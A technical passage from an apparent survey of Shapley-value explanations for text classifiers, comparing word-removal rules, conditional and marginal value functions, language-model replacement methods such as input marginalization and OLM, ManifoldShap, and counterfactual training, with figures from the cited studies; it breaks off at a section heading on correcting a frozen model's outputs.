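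In their introduction, Jain and colleagues treat text as the easy case because words, unlike pixels, can simply be removed. Their remedy for images is closest to blocking attention in a text model. Its good results may not carry over to text, because neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object, whereas a single "not" can decide the meaning of a sentence. The pattern of gaps may also matter. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing random square patches lowered accuracy and class entropy faster than removing the most important regions first, and suggests the shape of the mask as a factor.

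#### Measurements on recent language models

Sridhar and colleagues studied images, tables and medical exam questions, and found that the bias depends strongly on the share of the input removed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) give the clearest recent figures for text. They tested eight large language models on sentence pairs like those in SNLI, deleted whole word classes, such as all nouns, and counted how often each model gave its most frequent answer.

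When the texts had no nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in each of three test sets, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 90% of the items in one of these sets, RTE. With complete texts, these shares were between 51% and 64%. On RTE, where the only possible answers are yes and no, the share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most common answer rose from 59% with complete texts to 93% without nouns. If the most common answer was the same both times, this is a missingness bias of about 0.30 by the KL formula. For GPT-4o, an older model, the share rose from 38% to 65% on MNLI, which has three possible answers. The two OLMo 3 models were less affected.

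Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from this preference for one answer. For each type of alteration, they calculated each answer's average score over all items and subtracted it before choosing the highest-scoring answer. This removes a constant preference but leaves the differences between items intact. GPT-4o's accuracy on MNLI then fell by 20.9 points instead of 28.2, so about a quarter of the original drop came from the preference. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage over guessing before the correction and 49% after it. Its scores still reflected much of the information needed for the task, although its answers hardly varied.

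These tests delete one word class throughout a dataset, while SHAP removes random mixtures of words, so the percentages don't apply directly to SHAP. But the tests show that recent models are still prone to strong bias when words are missing.

#### What a lean does to the attributions

Some biases in the model's output distort attributions less than others. Suppose the removal rule raises the output by an amount b(s) that depends only on the number s of words kept and is zero for the complete text. Because this amount doesn't depend on which words are kept, it changes the attribution of each of the M words by the same amount, −b(0)/M. For example, if the output for a twenty-word review with all its words removed is 0.30 too high, each word's attribution falls by 0.015. The ranking of the words stays the same, although an attribution just above zero may become negative.

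Real shifts also depend on which words remain. In the "not bad" example, switching from deletion to mask tokens raised the invented outputs by 0.20 for the text with no words, by 0.10 for "not" and by 0.15 for "bad". Under the rule for a uniform shift, each word's Shapley value would fall by 0.10. Instead, the value fell by 0.125 for "not" and by 0.075 for "bad", because the shift was larger when only "bad" was kept. Larger differences between shifts can also change the ranking of the words.

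### The influence of the random seed

The usual objection to out-of-distribution texts is that nobody can tell whether an output fell because the text lost information or because it looked strange. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak when the subject is one particular trained model, because the model's output clearly changed as a result of the explainer replacing some words. A model for which such texts had been normal in training would be a different model. The correction by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis partly separates the effect of lost information from the effect of strangeness, but it subtracts an average over a whole dataset, and an explanation of one review has no comparable average.

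Hase and colleagues base their own objection on what readers expect. They suggest that people take an attribution to reflect how the model learned from its data to treat a word as evidence. When the data contain no texts like the altered ones, the random seed and the model's prior also become important. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, while the prior consists of tendencies that come from the model's design instead of the training data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it reflects such influences while readers believe it reflects something else.

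Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. An explainer that uses mask tokens must compare each word with a lone mask token, which never appears in the dictionary. With only one word, the Shapley value is simply

φ(word) = f(word) − f(mask token)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models trained with different seeds both give "fine" a positive probability of 0.60, but one gives the mask token 0.70 and the other gives it 0.40. The attribution of "fine" is then −0.10 in the first model and 0.20 in the second, even though the two models could give the same probability for every real word.

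The example is deliberately extreme, since a longer review with only a few missing words leaves the model more text to use. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that seeds also affect predictions on ordinary texts, so the difference is one of degree. Their claim about readers' expectations is plausible, but they don't test it with readers. A user can test the claim about seeds more easily by training the same classifier several times with different seeds and comparing the attributions for reviews on which all versions make the same prediction.

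### Five removal rules compared

If unfamiliar texts are the problem, a removal rule that lowers the classifier's accuracy less should be preferable. Hase and colleagues compared five rules on two datasets, SNLI and SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models and ten models of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with different seeds. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were.

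The rules were blocked attention, mask tokens, deletion, zero vectors and an average over replacements generated by a language model. Blocked attention and mask tokens did best. The table shows the largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy, that the better of these two had over the third-best rule.

| Classifier | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

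Other gaps were wider. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Averaging over generated replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule, although it probably produces the most realistic texts. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. These two rules differ only in the position numbers of the remaining words, so the renumbering must account for the gap.

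Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or mask tokens for ordinary classifiers, but they get better results when they also train the classifier on altered texts. Their recommendation is less helpful for generative models that have no mask token.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how familiar a text is. A rule that lets the model recover missing words, as mask tokens may do with BERT, can score well because it removes less information. A generated replacement can score badly even when the new text is familiar. If "dull" replaces "brilliant" in a favourable review, "negative" may be the correct label for the new text, but the test counts it as an error. The comparison shows which rules best preserve the original label. This is related to familiarity but doesn't show whether the outputs are suitable for a Shapley explanation.

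### Is odd behaviour still the model's behaviour?

A defender of SHAP can reply that a model's outputs on strange texts are still its outputs. Hase and colleagues accept this as a claim about cause and effect. Feng and colleagues make a similar point using a SQuAD question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. Without "Broncos", people cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same answer and its confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.92. An explainer that removes one word at a time would therefore give "Broncos" a low score. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model and regard the explanation as accurate, because the name had little effect on the model's output.

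A model's output on an incomplete text can also reflect patterns it learned from data. In MNLI, for instance, words such as "not" in the hypothesis often signal a contradiction because of how the annotators wrote the examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 54.3% of the items correctly. When they removed nouns from the premise-hypothesis pairs, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less accuracy on those items than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and similar words, its accuracy fell more on those items than on the rest.

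The pattern also held on new sentence pairs that no model could have seen in training. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage over guessing on pairs in the style of MNLI (50–75%) than on pairs written to avoid MNLI's best-known cues (37–57%). The models' behaviour on damaged text therefore came partly from shortcuts that a developer would want to know about. The argument about seeds doesn't apply to this part of the output, because a model that learned a shortcut from the data would probably learn it again in another training run.

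The reply is strongest when the user looks at the altered texts and their outputs one by one. The "Broncos" result is easy to interpret because it compares a complete question with the same question missing one word. A Shapley value averages that comparison with others in which most of the question is missing. In a twenty-word text, the comparison with the complete text has a weight of 1/20, the same as the comparison between the word alone and no words. If the output for no words depends mainly on the seed, or if a developer has manipulated the model's behaviour on such fragments, the attribution includes that effect without showing it separately.

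Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. A company whose classifier receives search queries or cut-off messages needs to know how it handles fragments, and can test this by running the classifier on them. Someone who asks why the classifier rejected a complete complaint wants to know how it processes complete complaints. The classifier's output for nineteen mask tokens and one word is relevant to that person only if it results from something the classifier also does when it processes the whole text.

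## Filling the gap with plausible words

A classifier's output on a mostly empty text can depend more on the random seed than on the words that remain. One remedy is to give the classifier only complete texts, with each gap filled by words that could really have stood there. The conditional value function, Lundberg and Lee's general definition, does this for every coalition:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

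X is a random text from the data. The average includes only texts that contain the review's kept words, so word combinations that never occur in the data cannot affect it.

When all words are kept, v(S) is the model's output on the review itself. When none are kept, it is the average output over the data. If the background sample represents the data well, the marginal value function gives the same values in these two cases, so the attributions have the same total under both value functions and differ only in how that total is divided among the words.

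In the "not bad" example, suppose that 40% of two-word reviews ending in "bad" begin with "not", 40% with "very" and 20% with "quite". After "not", reviewers write "bad" 50% of the time, "good" 30% and "okay" 20%. Suppose also that the classifier outputs 0.80 for "not bad", 0.03 for "very bad", 0.05 for "quite bad" and 0.10 for each of "not good" and "not okay".

v(bad) = 0.4·0.80 + 0.4·0.03 + 0.2·0.05 ≈ 0.34

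v(not) = 0.5·0.80 + 0.3·0.10 + 0.2·0.10 = 0.45

If the average output for all two-word reviews is 0.50, "not" gets about 0.20 and "bad" about 0.10. The classifier processes only ordinary phrases, but one of them is the original review, which moves both averages closer to 0.80.

In a small table, the explainer can look up the rows that match the kept values. This rarely works for text because a few words in fixed positions usually identify a single review. All words then tend to get equal credit, as with the unique records that Sundararajan and Najmi described. The explainer therefore needs a model of which words are likely to fill the gaps.

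### Two ways to estimate the averages

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) develops two general methods for estimating conditional values and tests them on tables and images, but not on text.

One method uses a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. An encoder compresses a complete input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an input from the list. A second encoder receives only the kept features and learns to produce lists similar to those for the complete input. To estimate v(S), the explainer draws several lists from the second encoder, decodes them into complete inputs and averages the outputs of the model being explained. The generative model depends only on the data, so it can be reused for every model trained on that data.

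The other method trains a surrogate model g to predict the original model's output from the kept features alone. Absent features have the value −1, which never occurs in the data. Training minimises

$$E\bigl[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\bigr]$$

over real inputs x and over coalitions drawn with the Shapley weights. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of outputs is their mean, so an ideal surrogate returns exactly the conditional average. The original model processes only complete, real inputs. The surrogate needs new training for each model, but Frye and colleagues found that it required about ten times fewer model evaluations than the generative method for the same precision.

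They measured the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S):

| Data | Marginal replacement | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (table) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone, a shellfish (table) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income (table) | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST digits (images) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach zero because the kept features do not fully determine the output. The drug data consist of ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The surrogate's error was very close to this minimum. These figures measure how well each method approximates the conditional average. They cannot establish that this average is the right basis for an explanation, because the marginal value function is not designed to approximate it.

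An experiment with artificial data tests the explanations more directly. Each of 10,000 records has 20 numbers. In 99% of the records, all 20 are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five are readings of the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with 100% accuracy, and in a correct explanation the first five numbers should have the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement can create an outlier by combining two normal records with different hidden values, which is why it failed more often.

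Yeh and colleagues doubt that either method delivers the true conditional average. They prove that the surrogate, which learns only from the original model's outputs on the dataset, fits those data best by returning the average over matching records. A sufficiently flexible surrogate would therefore run into the problem of unique records again, although they concede that strong regularisation may prevent this. The autoencoder can change the features it is supposed to keep, which in text would mean altering words in the coalition.

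### Replacing one word with a language model

Language models offer a more direct way to fill gaps in text, since BERT's pretraining consisted largely of predicting masked words. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use these predictions to score words one at a time. They mask word i, obtain a probability for each of the 30,522 items in BERT's vocabulary, and run the classifier on the text with each candidate in place:

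$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde{x}_i\in V}p(y\mid \tilde{x}_i,x_{-i})\;p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i})$$

V is the vocabulary, x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and x̃ᵢ is a candidate replacement. The first factor is the classifier's output, and the second is BERT's probability for the candidate. The attribution is the base-2 log-odds of the original output minus the base-2 log-odds of this average.

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", their classifier's probability for "positive" falls from 0.979 to 0.890 when a padding token replaces the second comma. By itself, this change would give the comma a score of about 2.5. Replacing the comma with "a" lowers the probability only to 0.977, a change of 0.13 on the same scale. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this candidate has little effect on the average.

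Running the classifier 30,522 times for each word would take too long. Kim and colleagues drop candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities. This leaves 791 candidates per word on average, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Raising the threshold to 0.001 leaves 33 candidates and lowers the correlation to 0.993.

They compared the method against replacing words with padding tokens, which they call "zero erasure", and against replacing them with unknown-word tokens. They left out mask tokens because these never appear in the classifiers' training data.

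- On 700 film-review sentences, they gradually replaced the words with the highest attributions, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A smaller area means a faster fall. It was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for unknown-word tokens and 0.528 for padding tokens.
- In 100 reviews, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words that annotators had marked as positive, compared with 64% for padding tokens.
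- Words that annotators had marked as neutral had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding tokens.

The differences in the first test are small, and BERT also supplied the test's replacement words, which may favour a method based on BERT. The other two tests measure agreement with people's judgements of sentiment, not with what the classifier uses. A low average score for neutral words is ambiguous because input marginalization tends to lower the scores of all predictable words.

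Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, noticed this when they tried BERT replacements for hate speech classifiers. BERT often put almost all its probability on one or a few very common words, and they cite evidence that it guesses a masked word correctly about half the time. If BERT gives the original word a probability p and the average output for all other candidates is m, the fall in the classifier's probability is

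$$f(x)-\bigl[p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,m\bigr]=(1-p)\,\bigl[f(x)-m\bigr]$$

A word that BERT predicts with a probability of 0.98 keeps only 2% of the effect that replacing it with a different word would have. For example, the second half of a fixed phrase could get a score close to zero even if the classifier depended on it.

The choice of language model also affects the scores. With the standard BERT, Kim and colleagues obtained scores of 0.256 for "film" and 0.631 for "movie" in examples where neither word should convey much sentiment. After they fine-tuned BERT on the film reviews, which changed its estimates of likely words but not the classifier, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

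Input marginalization is not a Shapley method. It removes each word from the otherwise complete text, a comparison that has a weight of only 1/M in a Shapley value. Its scores also need not add up to the difference between the full output and a baseline. In the "not bad" example, removing only "not" lowers the probability by 0.46, and removing only "bad" lowers it by 0.35. These add up to 0.81, whereas the Shapley values add up to 0.30.

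### How much the scores change

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) independently proposed nearly the same method, called OLM. It uses differences in probability instead of log-odds and estimates the average from random replacements, 100 per word in the main example. To show why grammar matters, Harbecke and Alt describe a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting a word from a favourable review could change the prediction dramatically, whatever the word meant, while deleting one from an unfavourable review would change nothing.

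They explained RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks and calculated the correlation between OLM's scores and those from two simpler removal rules. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores within each sentence rise and fall in exact proportion.

| Task | Deletion | Unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
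| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The correlations are lowest for grammatical acceptability, plausibly because deleting almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical, whereas a language model tends to choose a replacement that fits. The removal rule strongly affects the scores, but the figures don't show which scores describe the classifier better. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there was no general way to evaluate explanations.

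In one example, the classifier correctly labels the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" negative, and only OLM and its variant OLM-S give "forced" a high score. Replacing "forced" with "warm" or "beautiful" lowers the probability of "negative" to below 0.001, although the review still calls the film condescending. With "cold" or "old", the probability stays at almost 1. OLM-S reports the standard deviation of these probabilities, which measures how much the prediction depends on that position. The standard deviation does not depend on the original word, so it cannot show whether "forced" itself supports the negative prediction.

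### Filling many gaps at once

For a Shapley value, the language model has to fill about half the words on average, not just one. Kim and colleagues give a formula for two missing words, i and j, which fills one gap and then uses the new word when filling the other:

$$p(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j\mid x_{-i,j})=p(\tilde{x}_j\mid x_{-i,j})\;p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i},\tilde{x}_j)$$

In this formula, x₋ᵢ already contains the replacement for word j. Filling each gap independently would be simpler but could produce words that do not fit together, such as "Hong York" when both words of "Hong Kong" are missing.

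With 33 candidates per gap, two gaps can be filled in 1,089 ways and ten gaps in about 1.5 million billion, so the explainer has to draw a sample. For a twenty-word text, KernelSHAP evaluates 2,088 coalitions by default. Ten random fillings per coalition would require 20,880 runs of the classifier. If the language model fills one gap at a time, it would also have to run about 209,000 times, because ten words are missing on average.

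Harbecke and Alt warn that combining their method with SHAP could increase the language model's error as more words are hidden. Kim and colleagues stop their test after replacing 20% of the words because BERT's pretraining masks only part of each text. When a coalition keeps only one or two words out of twenty, BERT receives a very unfamiliar input, so the language model now has the problem that the classifier had. The order in which BERT fills the gaps can also affect the result, because its training doesn't ensure that its predictions for different positions are consistent.

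With no words kept, BERT would have to generate an entire review. The explainer can avoid this by averaging the classifier's outputs over real reviews, which is the exact definition of v(no words). But if BERT fills the other gaps with text unlike reviews, the first word added would also receive credit for the difference between real reviews and BERT's text.

### Generated text and mask tokens in hate speech detection

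To get more varied replacements, Balkır and colleagues used a different language model, a version of GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens. They fine-tuned it on about 130,000 online posts labelled as non-abusive, so the replacements rarely add new abuse. This also means the replacements don't come from the full conditional distribution, where an insult might often follow "I hate".

The method gives each word two scores instead of one Shapley value. Necessity measures how often replacing the word, and possibly some others, changes the "hateful" verdict, with more weight on texts in which fewer words change. Sufficiency measures how often the verdict remains when the word stays and others are replaced. In "I hate women", for example, "women" should be necessary for the "hateful" verdict but not sufficient, since mentioning women is not hateful.

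Balkır and colleagues explained the predictions of six BERT classifiers on openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims. They trained the classifiers on three datasets, each labeled for either hate speech or the broader category of abuse. In a second run, they put mask tokens in the same gaps. The table shows the average necessity of the word naming the target group.

| Classifier | "Women", generated text | "Women", mask tokens | "Muslims", generated text | "Muslims", mask tokens |
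|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Necessity is lower with mask tokens in every case, by 0.20 on average. This may be because the classifier still labels "I hate" followed by a mask token as hateful, but not a generated text such as "I hate surprises". The comparison cannot isolate the effect of realistic wording, because the generated words also come from neutral posts.

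Sufficiency, by contrast, differs by at most 0.01 between the two methods. This is surprising, because the sufficiency test can replace most of the sentence. Balkır and colleagues do not explain it, but they conclude that the overall trends are the same and that mask tokens may be preferable when speed matters more than transparency. Generated text lets a user read the altered sentences and judge whether they make sense.

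The scores also helped to predict errors. The classifier trained on the Founta hate labels flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims but 2% of those about women. Its sufficiency scores on the hateful sentences were 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women". SHAP scores did not show a similar contrast between two of the abuse classifiers. The average SHAP scores for "Muslims" were 0.39 and 0.37, although one classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. The sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. Mask tokens gave the same sufficiency scores, so the advantage over SHAP in this case came from measuring sufficiency separately, not from the generated text.

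### Credit for a word the model ignores

Even with a perfect language model, the conditional value function can give credit to words that the classifier does not use, as it did for unused features in Sundararajan and Najmi's examples. Suppose "Burkina" and "Faso" always occur together, in half of all texts. A classifier returns 1 if a text contains "Burkina" and 0 otherwise, and it ignores "Faso". For a text with both words, the values are:

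| Words kept | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Burkina" | 1 | 1 |
| "Faso" | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row for "Faso". Under the conditional value function, keeping "Faso" implies that "Burkina" is also present, so the output is 1. Under the marginal value function, "Burkina" is still present in only half of the replacements. The conditional attributions are

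φ(Burkina) = ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

φ(Faso) = ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

and the marginal ones are

φ(Burkina) = ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ(Faso) = ½·[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Input marginalization would give both words a score of zero. A good language model can restore either word from the other, so removing just one never changes the average output.

Researchers disagree about whether the conditional result is an error. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) hold that it is in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*. In their view, v(S) should capture the effect of setting the kept inputs to their values. Inserting "Faso" into the classifier's input does not insert "Burkina", even though seeing "Faso" in a text is evidence that "Burkina" is there too. Replacements should therefore not depend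 on the kept words. This gives the marginal value function, under which "Faso" scores zero.

Frye and colleagues defend the conditional result. Another classifier could use "Faso" and ignore "Burkina", and the two would give the same output for every real text. Conditional attributions are the same for both classifiers, while marginal attributions depend on texts that never occur. They think an explanation should reflect how a model depends on the information in a feature, not on the feature's place in a formula. They also point out that if a model predicts the true probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the label given the kept features.

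They checked this interpretation on the drug data by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched the conditional attributions of the original model. This match supports the claim that conditional attributions measure how informative a feature is about the label. It does not show that the original model uses the feature, which Janzing and colleagues dispute.

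According to Yeh and colleagues, Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depend on the application. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a user deleted "Faso" needs the answer for this particular classifier, whose output would not change. Someone who wants to know which parts of a text carry information about the label may reasonably give credit to both words.

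The marginal answer looks clear in this example because the classifier's rule is known. A neural classifier trained only on texts with both words or neither has no such simple rule. The objection about random seeds applies to its output for "Faso" alone, because retraining on the same data with a different seed could move the marginal credit from one word to the other.

### Two compromises

Yeh and colleagues and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* each propose a value function between these positions. Both proposals are partly meant to make explanations harder to manipulate by changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Neither paper tests its proposal on text.

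Joint Baseline Shapley, the method of Yeh and colleagues, uses a fixed reference x′ and multiplies the model's output by the probability density p of the altered input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})\;p(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

An input that almost never occurs has a density close to zero, so the model's output for it hardly matters. To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones and convert its output into a density. This is easier than estimating every conditional distribution. On a set of photographs from 50 categories, this classifier took 74 seconds to train, while a surrogate like the one Frye and colleagues use took 2,976 seconds.

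However, the attributions then explain the product of output and density, not the output alone. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives an extreme example with two independent, normally distributed features, where f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying f by the density cancels x₁, so in the version that averages over many references, x₁ gets zero credit although it is the only feature the model uses. Yeh and colleagues' own test on photographs fits this criticism. Removing the pixels that Joint Baseline Shapley ranked highest reduced the product faster than removing those ranked highest by the other methods, but Baseline Shapley was better at identifying pixels whose removal reduced the output itself.

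This would be a serious problem for text, because some sentences are far more probable than others. If the reference text were a thousand times as common as the review, v(no words) could be far larger than v(all words) even when the classifier gave the review a much higher output. The attributions would then mostly reflect how common the wording is.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* keeps the output unchanged and restricts the inputs instead. Its method, ManifoldShap, draws replacements as the marginal value function does, discards combinations outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs, and averages the rest:

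$$v(S)=\frac{E\bigl[f(x_S;X_{N\setminus S})\,g(x_S;X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]}{E\bigl[g(x_S;X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]}$$

Here g is 1 for inputs inside Z and 0 for all others, and in practice a trained classifier estimates it. Enlarging Z brings the attributions closer to the marginal ones but excludes fewer unrealistic inputs.

The paper tests ManifoldShap on artificial data with two features that have a correlation of 0.85. The model uses only the first feature. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature above the first for 4% of the data points, compared with none for the marginal method, about 20% for the averaged version of Joint Baseline Shapley and more than 30% for the conditional method.

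The results are worse when words are very closely linked. The table shows each method applied to "Burkina" and "Faso" in two cases. In the first, the words always occur together. In the second, 45% of texts contain both words, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only "Burkina" and 5% contain only "Faso". The reference for Joint Baseline Shapley contains neither word.

| Value function | Always together: "Burkina", "Faso" | Usually together: "Burkina", "Faso" |
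|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20 |
| ManifoldShap, all combinations that occur | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |
| ManifoldShap, only combinations in more than 10% of texts | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

When the words always occur together, both compromises give "Faso" the same undeserved credit as the conditional method. When the words usually but not always occur together, ManifoldShap's result depends entirely on whether the region includes texts with only one of them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* acknowledges that restricting the inputs makes the attributions less accurate when realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space. Text is an extreme case, because very few strings of words are sentences that somebody might write.

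This also makes ManifoldShap hard to compute for text. Suppose a random replacement has a 10% chance of fitting its surroundings and a coalition has ten gaps. If the gaps were independent, only one in ten billion combinations would pass the test. A language model could propose better replacements, but they would then depend on the kept words, as they do in the conditional value function.

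## Training or recalibrating the model to handle missing words

Generating realistic replacement words takes a lot of computation, and the language model that supplies them must predict them from texts that are missing most of their words. A developer can instead leave the altered texts as they are and adapt the classifier to them, either by training it on texts with missing words or by correcting its outputs afterwards.

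### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues propose doubling every training batch. Each text appears once in full and once with most of its tokens removed, both times with the same label. The altered copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this method counterfactual training and tested its effect on BERT's accuracy on complete texts from six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
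|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 85.84% | 85.08% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74.16% | 73.76% |
| FEVER | Checking claims against a document | 89.66% | 89.72% |
| Evidence Inference | Findings of clinical trials | 58.81% | 57.35% |
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment | 92.89% | 92.43% |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 68.96% | 67.76% |

Counterfactual training lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but it makes the classifier much more robust to missing words. With BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points when random tokens were removed. It also almost eliminated the differences between removal rules, although blocking attention was still 2.23 points better than using zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were removed. Hase and colleagues did not train with generated replacement words because this would have taken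 too much computation.

The classifier also became less confident about fragments. With ordinary training, BERT was slightly more confident on the best fragments of SNLI texts than on the complete texts. After counterfactual training, it was 14.16 points less confident on even the best fragments than on the complete texts.

Keeping the original label may seem wrong when the removed words determined it. If "great" disappears from "a great film", nothing in "a film" supports the label "positive". But the classifier sees many such fragments with different labels. Suppose that 52% of the reviews that shrink to "a film" are positive. If the classifier outputs q for this fragment, its average loss is

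$$-0.52\,\ln q-0.48\,\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = 0.52. An ideal classifier trained this way therefore returns the probability of the label given the words that remain. Frye and colleagues' conditional value function has the same meaning when the model predicts true probabilities, but here no language model has to fill the gaps.

The result also shares a drawback of the conditional value function. Suppose a label depends only on "Burkina", but "Burkina" and "Faso" always occur together in the original texts. When only "Faso" remains in an altered text, it still predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier learns to use it and the two words get equal credit. The credit for "Faso" correctly describes the retrained classifier, but the classifier may have learned to use that word only because training removed "Burkina" from some texts.

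The removal rates are not ideal for SHAP either. In a twenty-token text, the altered copies keep 1, 2, 4 or 10 tokens. They never keep 11 to 19, although nearly half of KernelSHAP's samples do. This gap may be harmless, since the classifier trains on texts with ten tokens and on complete ones. The lack of fully hidden texts is more serious, because KernelSHAP must match the classifier's output for a fully hidden text exactly. A developer could add such texts to the training data, which would teach the classifier to return the overall share of each class for them.

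Hase and colleagues proposed the method to make attributions depend less on the random seed, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this. Their robustness test measures accuracy, not whether classifiers trained with different seeds give the same words similar attributions.

### Word dropout in language models

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) introduces a similar method, developed independently, for models that predict the next word. The method is meant to find a short set of earlier words from which the model still predicts the same next word. Hase and colleagues consider it equivalent to counterfactual training with blocked attention.

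Vafa and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial language in which the correct predictions are known. Each string has 17 random 0s and 1s, followed by an equals sign and whichever digit is more common. If only one of the 17 digits is visible and it is a 1, the probability that 1 is the more common digit is about 0.60. They trained one model on complete strings and another with word dropout, which hides random tokens during training. The two models performed equally well on complete strings. When few digits were visible, the model trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities, while the other model's predictions did not reflect the uncertainty.

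When "the" was the only visible word and stood anywhere but in the first position, GPT-2's top prediction for the next word was another "the". Blocking attention to missing words produces inputs like this. Fine-tuning with word dropout largely removed this error.

If training keeps each of the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can read with a probability of one half, 99% of the altered texts have between 464 and 560 tokens left, and texts with fewer than ten practically never occur. Vafa and colleagues therefore use the complete text half the time. Otherwise they choose the number of kept tokens at random, with every number from one to the full length equally likely. This happens to match the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to each possible number of other words present.

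Fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took 15 hours on one graphics processor. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.3 to 17.1 on complete texts. Vafa and colleagues attribute this improvement to the similarity between the test texts and the fine-tuning texts, not to word dropout.

Fine-tuning also shortened the explanations. The prompts mentioned one word of a pair, such as a country and its capital, then added an irrelevant sentence and asked for the other word. The set of words that sufficed for the prediction shrank from 13.1 to 7.1 tokens on average, and the share of sets without any word from the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%. These figures compare two different models, so the fine-tuned model may need fewer words, or the original may have needed extra words only to compensate for the gaps. Vafa and colleagues did not compute Shapley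 values.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

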